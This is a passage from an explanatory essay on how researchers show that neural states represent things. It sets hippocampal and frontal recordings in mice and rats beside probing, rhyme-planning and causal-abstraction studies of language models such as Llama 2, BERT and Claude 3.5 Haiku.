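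To separate the readings, researchers ask whether the coming turn helps to explain a cell's firing once they know the rat's speed and posture, or whether I(turn; r | movement) is greater than zero in the notation above. *Early Spatial and Contextual Coding Deficits in Hippocampal CA1 Precede Performance Decline*, a recent study of mice, shows how they now test this. It divides the stem into 1-centimetre bins and compares a cell's average activity before left and right turns in each. It then shuffles the "left" and "right" labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. A cell passes if its real difference exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones in at least one bin. This is fairly generous if each bin has its own threshold, because a cell with no preference gets several chances to pass. A second test accounts for running speed.

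Such corrections only work for measured movements. One group therefore held a rat's head still on a treadmill and moved the whole treadmill through a maze to control the animal's position, heading and speed. They counted 82% of the cells as splitters, but they used an unusually loose definition that included any cell whose activity on the two routes was not significantly correlated. Overall, the evidence suggests that many place cells distinguish between journeys, though the share depends heavily on the method.

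That still leaves open whether these cells signal the destination or the route. Grieves, Wood and Dudchenko (2016), in *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, built a maze with four routes from one start box to three goal boxes. Two of the routes led to the same central goal. On the stretch that all four routes share, a cell should fire alike for these two routes if it signals the destination, and differently if it signals the route.

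In eight rats, the researchers found 48 cells whose firing on this stretch either singled out one route or grouped the two central routes together. Fifteen singled out an outer route, which doesn't help decide the question. Of the other 33, 31 singled out a central route and only two grouped the central routes together. The published figure of 95.8% for route-dependent cells includes the 15 outer-route cells, but without them it is still 94%.

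Route may not be the correct explanation either. Duvelle and colleagues point out that when the route changes, so does the series of turns, and often the situation in the task, such as which arm now holds the food. Separating all of these in one experiment would take a specially designed maze.

### Places and dates in a language model

Words can introduce confounds, just as a rat's posture can. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported decoding the locations of places and the dates of people, works and news headlines from Llama 2, a family of language models Meta released in 2023. They entered a name into the model, recorded the activations at the end of the name, and fitted a linear decoder with a penalty on large weights.

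Garg has since compared their scores with those of a second decoder that doesn't use the model. It uses only the spelling of each name, represented by how often each run of two to four characters occurs. Both decoders are trained on the same names and tested on the same held-out names. The table gives R² for both and identifies the two Llama models by their size in billions of weights.

| What the decoder predicts | From spelling alone | From Llama 2 7B | From Llama 2 70B |
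|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, partly because some inputs state the location, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". For places worldwide, it leaves 39% of the variation unexplained, and the decoder on the smaller model explains about 70% of that remainder. In New York City, the decoder on the smaller model does worse than spelling, and the one on the larger model scores too close to spelling to count as better. The New York scores can't show that either model has a map of the city, because borough names and numbers in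 the inputs could produce them.

These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, even though the letters of "Paris" don't spell out a latitude. The name identifies the city, and therefore its location, so in the technical sense it already carries all the information. Training has given the model a way to turn names into activations from which a weighted sum recovers the latitude.

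The decoder might also be combining simpler facts. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used a fitting procedure to find which functions of a date or location were easiest to read from Llama 2 7B. The dates came from 29,503 songs, films and books, and half of each dataset was kept for testing. Some functions were easier to read than the date or coordinates themselves. Together, they nearly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many US states, from one another. A decoder that placed every town at the centre of its state would score well in a country 58 degrees of longitude wide, so a good score doesn't require anything like a continuous map.

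Gurnee and Tegmark tried to rule this out by leaving whole regions out of the decoder's training data. A decoder trained without any towns in Iowa can't have learned where to put "Iowa". In New York City, their decoders did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training, which agrees with the spelling comparison.

However, the language model itself had been trained on text about Iowa. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, by Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), withholds regions from the model as well. They trained three recent models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings, and tested them in areas the listings had not covered. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at reproducing descriptions of locations from their training, but models that received the location as a vector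 designed to preserve distances did better in the new areas. Accurately recalling facts about places is therefore different from working out what lies between them.

### Ruling out easier explanations for a good score

A large decoder may succeed by memorising. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task as a check for this. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. In the control task, each word gets a fixed random label, so that "table" is always A and "run" is always B. The test sentences are new but contain words from the training data, so a decoder can do well by memorising each word's label.

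If a decoder scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the random one, much of its real-task score may come from memorisation. A smaller decoder that scores 95% and 60% would be better evidence, even though it is less accurate on the real task. Researchers therefore limit the decoder's size, usually by making it linear or penalising large weights. Neither precaution is enough by itself, since decoders can score well even on untrained networks.

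Random assignment can also test a direction. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked with commercial models that supply only a final vector for each text. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones and ranked other texts by date along the resulting direction. As a control, they assigned texts to "early" and "late" at random, which should produce a direction that cannot rank texts by date. For State of the Union addresses, they also analysed Republican and Democratic presidents separately, because the direction might otherwise reflect party rather than date.

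Testing a decoder on a different kind of input often reveals more than testing it on more of the same. Garg revisits a decoder meant to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of Llama 2. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the decoder for the 13-billion-weight model was right about only 7% of statements that one number is smaller than another, compared with 50% for random guessing. The decoder had apparently learned something closer to "the first number is larger", which holds for the true statements in the first set but the false ones in the second.

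Training on both sets removed this shortcut. The decoder then reached 97% on statements about Spanish and English translations, while a decoder given only the wording stayed at chance. This is much stronger evidence that the model's activations distinguish true from false statements than a high score on more number comparisons would be.

### From readable to used

A decoder that passes all these checks shows only that the information is present and readable, not that anything in the system uses it. Rats can run the simple T-maze task without the hippocampus, according to Duvelle and colleagues, even though more than 40% of its active place cells fire differently on left and right runs. *Sequential-Context-Dependent Hippocampal Activity Is Not Necessary to Learn Sequences with Repeated Elements*, by Bower, Euston and McNaughton (2005), likewise found that rats could learn sequences with repeated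 elements without hippocampal activity that differed between the repeats.

Recordings can hint at whether the brain uses some neural activity if the stimulus stays the same while the response changes. Some moving patterns can be seen as going in either of two directions, and an animal's reports switch between them even though the pattern is the same. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which activity in MT, a brain area that responds to motion, predicted which direction the animal would report. Since the pattern was constant, it could not have produced this match by driving the activity and the report separately. But another part of the brain might have determined the direction first and then influenced both MT and the report, which would produce the same recordings.

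## Evidence from persistence: memories, sequences and plans

The commuter reads the timetable in the morning and acts on it in the evening, when it is out of sight. Suppose two evenings are alike except that the timetable showed 17:40 on the first morning and 18:10 on the second. If the commuter leaves half an hour later on the second evening, nothing in front of them can explain the difference, so something must have carried the information through the day.

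The data processing inequality makes this more precise. Suppose four departure times are equally likely and the commuter always leaves at the right one, so their departure time carries 2 bits about the timetable. Whatever connects the morning to the evening must carry at least 2 bits about the timetable at noon and at every other moment in between. The inequality doesn't determine where this information is. It could be in neurons that fire all day, in altered connections between neurons that are silent at noon, or outside the brain, if the commuter has the timetable in a pocket.

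A state can last and have effects without being a representation. A sunburn, for example, outlasts the sun exposure and changes how a person sits for days afterwards. S is a better candidate because it preserves a particular detail, and the commuter's later behaviour fits that detail. The monkey in the delayed-response task had to keep one such detail for a few seconds, whereas a schedule holds several in order.

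### Mice on a loop of four rewards

El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) report the closest animal case to a schedule in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*. They trained 13 mice in a three-by-three maze of platforms, four of which gave water, but only in a fixed, repeating order. Once a mouse had practised one sequence, the experimenters moved the water to other platforms but kept the same four-step loop. Nine of the mice worked through 40 sequences.

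The mice learned the loop itself as well as the individual sequences. On the first run of a new sequence, experienced mice that had just found the fourth reward took the shortest path back to the first more often than chance would predict, although they had never made that trip in that sequence. They also did this more often than they returned to the first reward too early, from the second or third.

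In seven of the mice, the researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobes. Their main analyses use 1,252 neurons followed over two days, across as many as six sequences. Of these neurons, 74% fired at a particular stage of the journey to the next reward, whichever reward it was. The stages lengthened in proportion to the journey, so a neuron that fired in the last third fired for the last 3 seconds of a 9-second journey and the last 5 seconds of a 15-second one.

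Of the 1,252 cells, 738 also preferred one of the four legs of the loop. When the water moved, only 24% of such cells kept their preferred leg, about what would be expected by chance. When the same sequence came back later in the day, 78% kept it. El-Gaby and colleagues propose that each cell follows the mouse's progress from one particular step, such as drinking at platform 1, which they call the cell's anchor. Some cells fire at the anchor, and others fire a fixed distance further round the loop.

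Suppose a cell fires at platform 5 when water appears at platforms 1, 9, 5 and 7, in that order. Three explanations fit this firing, and changing the order distinguishes between them.

| What the firing depends on | Order 1, 9, 5, 7 | Order 4, 8, 1, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Being at platform 5 | Fires at 5 | Fires at 5, if the mouse passes it |
| Reaching the third reward | Fires at 5 | Fires at 1 |
| Being two rewards past the water at platform 1 | Fires at 5 | Fires at 4 |

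If the proposal is right, a group of cells with the same anchor and different lags shows how long ago, measured in rewards, the mouse was at that anchor. Because the loop repeats, the group also shows how soon the mouse is due back there. With one group for every step, including the unrewarded platforms, the activity at a single moment shows all the coming steps. El-Gaby and colleagues call these groups structured memory buffers. They hold the order of events rather than clock times.

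### How the researchers measured the lag

El-Gaby and colleagues expressed the lag as an angle, where 360° is the full loop and 90° is the distance from one reward to the next. They measured it in three ways, each time fitting it on some sequences and testing it on one they had left out.

For each cell, the researchers found the step, called the anchor, that best lined up its firing across the fitted sequences. They then checked whether the cell fired at the same lag from the anchor in the sequence left out of the fit. Of the 738 cells, 39% kept their lag, against 25% expected by chance. Cells that fire at the anchor could be responding to the mouse's current surroundings, so the researchers repeated the test without them, and 36% of the remaining 545 cells passed.

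An ordinary place-cell map plots a cell's firing against the animal's current location. In the second method, the researchers also plotted firing against where the mouse had been at each earlier point in the loop, then looked for the lag at which a cell's maps agreed across sequences. The third method was a regression that predicted each cell's activity from every possible step and lag at once. The fits from both methods matched the left-out sequence better than chance, again even for cells that fire away from their anchor.

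These effects are reliable but moderate. About three in five cells failed the first test, perhaps because the recordings are noisy or because some cells have several anchors, which the proposal allows. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the population better than a claim about any one cell. In a further test, two of the mice learned loops of five rewards. Some of their cells fired more than four rewards after the anchor, a longer lag than a loop of four allows, and these lags also tended to stay the same across sequences.

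### Remembering a step or planning to repeat it

In a repeating loop, a mouse that drank at platform 1 two rewards ago will also drink there two rewards from now, so a cell that fires now could be part of a memory or a plan. The monkey experiment had the same problem because the cue and the response were on the same side.

Mice don't run every loop identically, and El-Gaby and colleagues used this variation to separate the two. They tested whether a mouse was more likely to return to a cell's anchor on the next run when the cell had fired unusually strongly at its usual lag. Habit could produce such a link, so their statistical model also included the mouse's choices on the ten previous runs. Stronger firing still predicted a return, which on average came up to tens of seconds later (P = 0.007 over 131 sequences). Stronger firing by the same cells did not predict a return when it occurred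 at random moments, or a quarter, half or three quarters of a loop away from their usual lag.

The prediction is less well supported for platforms without water, which matter most for the claim that the buffers hold the whole route and not just the rewards. With each sequence as one data point, the link was not significant (P = 0.11). It was significant when the researchers counted each pairing of an anchor with a sequence separately (P = 0.008), but data points from the same session may not be independent.

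The researchers also recorded while the mice slept or rested outside the maze. Two cells with the same anchor and lags of 10° and 350° fire almost a whole loop apart during a run, but they are neighbours on a ring. During sleep, cells that were closer on the ring tended to fire together more. This tendency was modestly stronger for pairs that shared an anchor than for pairs that didn't (one-sided P = 0.036).

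So the ring persists during sleep, when the mice are not running the maze. However, the pattern was no stronger after the day's sequences than before them. This suggests that the sleep activity reflects the general shape of the loop, which the mice had practised on at least 20 earlier sequences, rather than the order they had learned that day.

The experimenters decided where the water was, so they can attribute the differences between sequences to its location. Nobody has shown that the activity in these cells carries the memory from one run to the next, or that it makes the mouse turn, because the evidence for both is correlational. As with the motion-sensitive area MT, another brain area could be driving both the cells and the behaviour. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest using light to activate the cells of a single buffer. If the buffer guides the mouse, this should bias a particular choice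 tens of seconds after the light has gone off.

### Fear of a box where nothing happened

*Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (Ramirez, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes an older experiment that did intervene on a memory. The researchers used mice in which active neurons could produce a protein that makes them fire under blue light, unless a drug in the food blocked its production. They withdrew the drug, let each mouse explore a box, A, and then put the drug back. Cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, that had been active in box A now responded to light.

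The next day the mice went into a different box, B, where they received foot shocks while light reactivated the cells from box A. Over the following two days the researchers put them back in box A and in another box, C, and measured how much they froze, a sign of fear. The eight mice froze in box A significantly more than before the shocks (P < 0.001), although nothing had ever hurt them there. In box C they froze no more than usual.

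Several controls support the conclusion that the reactivated cells caused this. Mice whose labelled cells contained only a dye went through the same boxes, shocks and light but did not come to fear box A, so the fear had not simply spread from one box to another. Mice with the light-sensitive protein did not come to fear it either if the researchers left the light off during the shocks. In the control most informative about content, the researchers labelled the cells active in box C instead. Those mice froze in box C and not in box A, so which box a mouse came to fear depended on which cells the light had reactivated.

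In a fourth box, which was new to them, the mice froze about 25% of the time while the light was on and at the usual low level while it was off. Another group learned to avoid whichever of two chambers the researchers had used for labelling. The false memory also interfered with the true one. Mice that had received light during the shocks later froze less in box B, where the shocks had really happened.

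The mouse was in box B during the shocks, so the labelled cells can't have been responding to box A. Yet the mouse learned as if box A had been there. This is also a case of misrepresentation produced by an intervention, since the mouse's state is false if it means that shocks happen in box A. The commuter who leaves at 17:55 for the 17:40 train is another such case.

When mice went back into box A, many of the same cells became active again, while box C activated a statistically independent set. Box A had therefore left a lasting change in which cells would respond to it, probably without those cells firing continuously from one day to the next. The light could bring the activity back without the box. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) tested a longer interval. Researchers labelled cells in mice 17 days old and reactivated them during shocks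 at 63 days. The mice then froze in the box they had explored in infancy.

The procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. There the cells active in boxes A and C overlapped by 30%, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that memories in CA1 depend more on when cells fire and less on which cells fire. If so, activating the right cells with light can still fail to recreate the state.

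A later study limits what we can conclude from drug-controlled labelling, which marks every cell active over minutes or hours. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) used a faster method that marks cells active during moments the researchers choose. They gave mice shocks in a box and labelled CA1 cells active during one of four periods, which were exploration before the first shock, the shocks themselves, bouts of freezing, and the time between those bouts. The next day they reactivated the labelled cells in a neutral box. The mice froze only when the cells had been labelled during shocks or freezing, and only silencing those cells reduced freezing in the original box.

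Cells active while the mouse explored had neither effect, though they would seem the natural candidates for representing the place. Silencing CA1 during the exploration did weaken the memory, so activity in that period matters for learning even though reactivating the cells doesn't bring the fear back. This doesn't contradict the 2013 result, which concerned the dentate gyrus and paired the reactivated cells with new shocks. But cells labelled during one experience can have very different causal roles. When light on a whole labelled group produces fear of box A, some of those cells may have nothing to do with representing the box.

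### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of a plan in a language model concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

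The researchers trained a second network with 30 million features to imitate much of the model's computation. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a recognisable subject, such as a particular word. They then traced "rabbit" back to the features that had contributed to it. Several important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" contributed to features for "rabbit" and "habit", which fit the rhyme but do not appear in the request.

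When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model switched to lines that ended in "habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and inserted a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line tended to end in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The state therefore specifies more than a sound. In this poem, the same intervention at any other position had no effect on the last word.

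In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

Inserting "rabbit" also changed the words before the rhyme. Without the insertion, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line about a peaceful night. With it, the model wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit.

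This earlier effect distinguishes a plan from an early guess about the last word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a state as a plan only if it causes the model to produce the planned word later and also shapes the text before that word so that the word fits. Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an", because the word after that will be "accountant". In Qwen-3 models, turning off the features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely.

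Lindsey and colleagues report one successful result that makes it less clear what the state represents. When they inserted "rabbit", the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which suggests that the feature may stand for a kind of animal as well as a word. The difference hardly matters in an ordinary couplet about a carrot, but it matters when the line has to rhyme with "grab it", because "rabbit" rhymes and "hare" doesn't.

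### Planning ahead or looking back

The commuter loses sight of the timetable, but a language model producing a new word can draw on the activations at every earlier position in the text. The state at the line break and the word at the end of the first line both stay available throughout the second line. When the model needs a rhyme, it can go back to "grab it", much as a commuter could check a timetable carried in a pocket.

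Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested which of the two positions open models rely on. While a model completed a couplet, they replaced its state at one position with its state from a couplet whose opening line had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the line break about halfway through the network switched the rhyme to the other couplet's sound in 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect, while replacing the state at the rhyme word worked well. A linear decoder could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in these models too, so they store the information there but apparently don't use it.

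Smaller models gave an even clearer negative result. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) inserted words at the line break in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. The inserted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. So the same kind of intervention can determine the next word in one model and the last word of the line in another. Jacopin then replaced the whole state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin doesn't regard this as refuting the Claude result, which came from a much larger model whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

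Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more willing to conclude that models plan, based on tests of 23 open models. They took the average difference in state between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the state at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the models to supply the missing last word. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards that rhyme.

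That last test is good evidence that the rhyme shapes the whole line. But for many models the vector worked best at the rhyme word, where it may have changed how the model represented the first line's sound. The model could then use that sound when producing later words, without having chosen a particular ending. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features of specific words and found that even the larger Qwen-3 models they studied seldom planned far ahead in couplets. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether keeping track of a rhyme counts as planning, or whether planning requires choosing a specific word.

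### What a plan corresponds to

A mouse cell's anchor is an event that has already happened, so researchers can watch the mouse drink at platform 1 and measure how long afterwards the cell fires. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches the line break, neither a rabbit nor the word "rabbit" is present for the state to match. The state could only correspond to the end of a line that the model hasn't written yet, and it helps to produce that ending.

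Being able to predict the last word from the model's state therefore doesn't show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A decoder could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's current state, even though the model only has to add 2 each time. The evidence that the model planned "rabbit" is that changing its state changed the line it wrote.

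Plans also need a different standard of error. If the commuter plans to set out at 17:25 and falls asleep at the desk, the plan has failed, but it wasn't false, as a belief in the wrong departure time would be. Whether the mouse's frontal activity counts as an error therefore depends on what the activity represents. Suppose the experimenters move the water and the frontal cells keep following the old order for one more run. Their activity is accurate as a memory of earlier visits but wrong as a forecast of where the water is. As a plan, it succeeds if the mouse reaches the old platform, even though the platform is dry.

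## Evidence from swapping states: the role in inference

The commuter's S has a role in inference if it is an intermediate step between the timetable and the time to leave. An intermediate step depends on some of the inputs, and later steps use it instead of going back to those inputs. If S is such a step, the commuter's later reasoning should follow S even when S conflicts with the timetable.

The swaps in Llama-3.1-8B tested for this kind of role. A swap is only a test if there is a prediction of its effect, so researchers write their hypothesis as a small algorithm, make matching changes in the algorithm and the network, and compare the results.

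### Three comparisons

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this with some help from symbols, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

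An obvious method is to compare the objects in the first pair, compare those in the second, and then compare the two results. If each object A₁ to A₄ is either 0 or 1, the steps are:

- B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
- C = 1 ("same") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 ("different")

These three lines describe a circuit with three logic gates. They also form a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from other variables. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the circuit outputs "different".

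An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If someone sets B₁ to 0, it no longer depends on A₁ and A₂, but the rule for C still applies, so C becomes 1 and the circuit answers "same". An interchange intervention takes the fixed value from a second input, called the source, while the circuit processes the original input, called the base. Here the source could be (1, 0, 1, 0), for which B₁ is 0.

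### A network built to follow the same steps

Geiger, Harding and Icard also construct a small neural network for the task. Its first hidden layer has four units, where max(0, …) turns any negative number into 0:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The second hidden layer adds and subtracts these:

- g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
- g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
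- g₃ = h₁ + h₂
- g₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄). The network's answer is "same" if y is 0 and "different" if y is greater than 0.

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first layer is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer is "different", matching the circuit's. On the source input (1, 0, 1, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Copying these two values into the first run changes its first layer to (1, 0, 1, 0) and its second to (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum inside the output is now −1.98, so y is 0 and the network's answer is "same", which matches the circuit's answer with B₁ set to 0.

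The network needs the two weights of −0.99 to answer correctly. If they were +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98 and the wrong answer, "different". If they were exactly −1, a single mismatched pair would give 0, and the network would answer "same" to everything. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version for three shapes, and its output has the same form, with weights of −(1 − ε) for some small ε.

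### When an algorithm describes a network

To compare the circuit with the network, researchers need an alignment map, which matches parts of the network to variables of the circuit. Here, h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. In the same way, h₃ and h₄ stand for B₂, and y stands for C. The second hidden layer doesn't stand for anything in the circuit.

Write τ for the function that translates a full state of the network into a state of the circuit, and ω for the function that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. The circuit H is a causal abstraction of the network L if, for every permitted intervention i,

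τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, then runs the circuit with it. In the example, both give B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1.

A single match is weak evidence, because the condition must hold for every permitted intervention. The version with three shapes has 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each comparison. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that confirms the match in every case. The smaller network can be checked without running every case, because its second layer uses only the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one.

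The pair h₁ and h₂ carries more information than B₁. The pair is (1, 0) if the first object is the larger number and (0, 1) if the second is, and the map translates both values into "mismatched". A decoder could read from the pair which object was larger, but the network discards that information when it adds the two units, so it doesn't affect the answer.

The word "permitted" matters too, because a map can mistranslate states that no input produces. Suppose a researcher sets h₁ and h₂ both to 0.5. No input can produce this state, since at least one of the two units is always 0. A map that only checks for equality translates the values into a matching pair, but they add up to 1, so the rest of the network responds as it would to a mismatched pair. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues leave their map undefined for such states. Interchange interventions copy values from real runs, so the map is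 defined for the values they use.

### Why trained networks need a rotation

The hand-built network keeps each comparison in its own two units. Training rarely produces anything so tidy, because it tends to spread several variables over the same units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a network that should answer "true" only when both its inputs are 1:

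- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 > 0

This network is right on all four inputs. A natural hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. If so, copying h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should make the network treat the first input as 1 and answer "true". But the copy only raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94, so the total is −0.26 and the network answers "false".

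The hypothesis has the right algorithm but puts the variable in the wrong place. The right directions are the original axes turned by 20 degrees, and the first input's value lies along one of them, (0.94, 0.34). The base has the value 0 along this direction and the source has 1, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base's hidden state, giving (0.60, 1.28). The total is then 0.08, and the network outputs "true".

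For a layer with hundreds of units, nobody can guess the right rotation. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many directions each variable of the algorithm may occupy.
2. A computer draws a base and a source, and works out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. It runs the network on both inputs, rotates both hidden states, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
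4. It compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error.

The computer repeats the last three steps many times, changing only the rotation and not the network's weights. Rotations lose no information, so rotating back restores everything except the copied coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form of the method, in which any invertible function can replace the rotation and some of the new coordinates hold activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

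Choosing the number of directions by hand requires a separate search for each number. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, learns the number as well. It gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the source's value to copy, and training adjusts these weights along with the rotation.

### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer:

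accuracy = (swaps with the predicted answer) / (all swaps tested)

Whether a score is good depends on the task. The "true" or "false" network above has four inputs, which makes 16 combinations of base and source. Copying h₁, the wrong location, still gives the predicted answer in 15 of them, or 94%. A swap that did nothing would score 75%, because the answer isn't supposed to change in 12 of the 16 cases. On the task with two pairs, half the swaps should change the answer if the examples are balanced, so swapping a state with no effect scores about 50%.

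Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on that task, using a random vector for each object. It was always right, even about objects it had never met. They then searched for three different algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. One makes both comparisons before combining them, one makes only the first comparison as a separate step, and one just keeps the first object's identity and does all the work at the end. These are the accuracies for layers of 16 units, with 8 directions for each variable:

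| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First comparison only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer fits the algorithm with both comparisons. By the second layer, the swaps barely work, perhaps because the network has already begun to combine the two results. With 8 directions each, the two variables fill the whole first layer, but 2 directions each were enough for an accuracy of 0.97.

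The rotation made most of the difference. When the researchers searched through groups of whole units instead, the best first-layer score was 0.60. The arrangement of whole units closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. Someone who had looked only at whole units would have concluded that the network doesn't make the two comparisons.

However, these scores come from the same swaps used to train the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. They show that some rotation makes the network behave like the algorithm on those swaps. To find out how much the search could achieve by luck, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, which answered at chance. In small networks, the search could not improve on 50%. But accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because a large enough set of random directions contains some that happen to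 push the answer the right way.

The paper presents this as a sign that the method can't build new behaviour out of random structure. That is convincing for a layer of 16 units, but less so for language models, because their layers have thousands of units and even a linear map can find a variable that the network does not use.

### A relation or the two things it relates

A perfect score may also fail to show what the state holds. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction. For example, "not playing an instrument" entails "not playing a sitar", but someone who isn't playing a sitar may be playing another instrument.

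A simple algorithm for this checks whether the first word entails the second and reverses the result if there is a negation. In the ninth of BERT's 12 layers, the search found 256 directions for the relation between the words and 256 for negation, and swapping states along them gave the predicted answer every time. This looks like good evidence that the layer represents whether one word entails the other.

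But a state that stored only the two words would pass the same test. Copying "taxi" and "car" into another sentence also copies the relation between them, which later layers could work out. The commuter example had the same problem, because a stored departure time and a stored leaving time both predicted 17:55.

To decide between the two readings, the researchers searched the 256 directions for a smaller part that held only one of the words. Such a part should not exist if the layer has already reduced the words to a yes or no. They found one, and swapping it worked 98% of the time. BERT's state at this layer is therefore closer to a record of the two words than to a yes-or-no judgement about them.

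The same search inside the equality network's first comparison scored 0.51, about chance, so the comparison can't be split into the objects it compares. This is much better evidence that the network represents sameness than its score of 1.00 on the first test, since the other network also scored 1.00.

### How much work the map may do

Rotations are simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard use another circuit to show what a more complicated map can do. It has two intermediate variables:

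- D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
- D₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four objects

The output copies D₂ and does not depend on D₁, so swapping D₁ alone has no effect on it. No part of this circuit holds the result for only the second pair, but D₁ and D₂ together determine it, since the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. A map can therefore translate D₁ into B₁, and the comparison of D₁ with D₂ into B₂.

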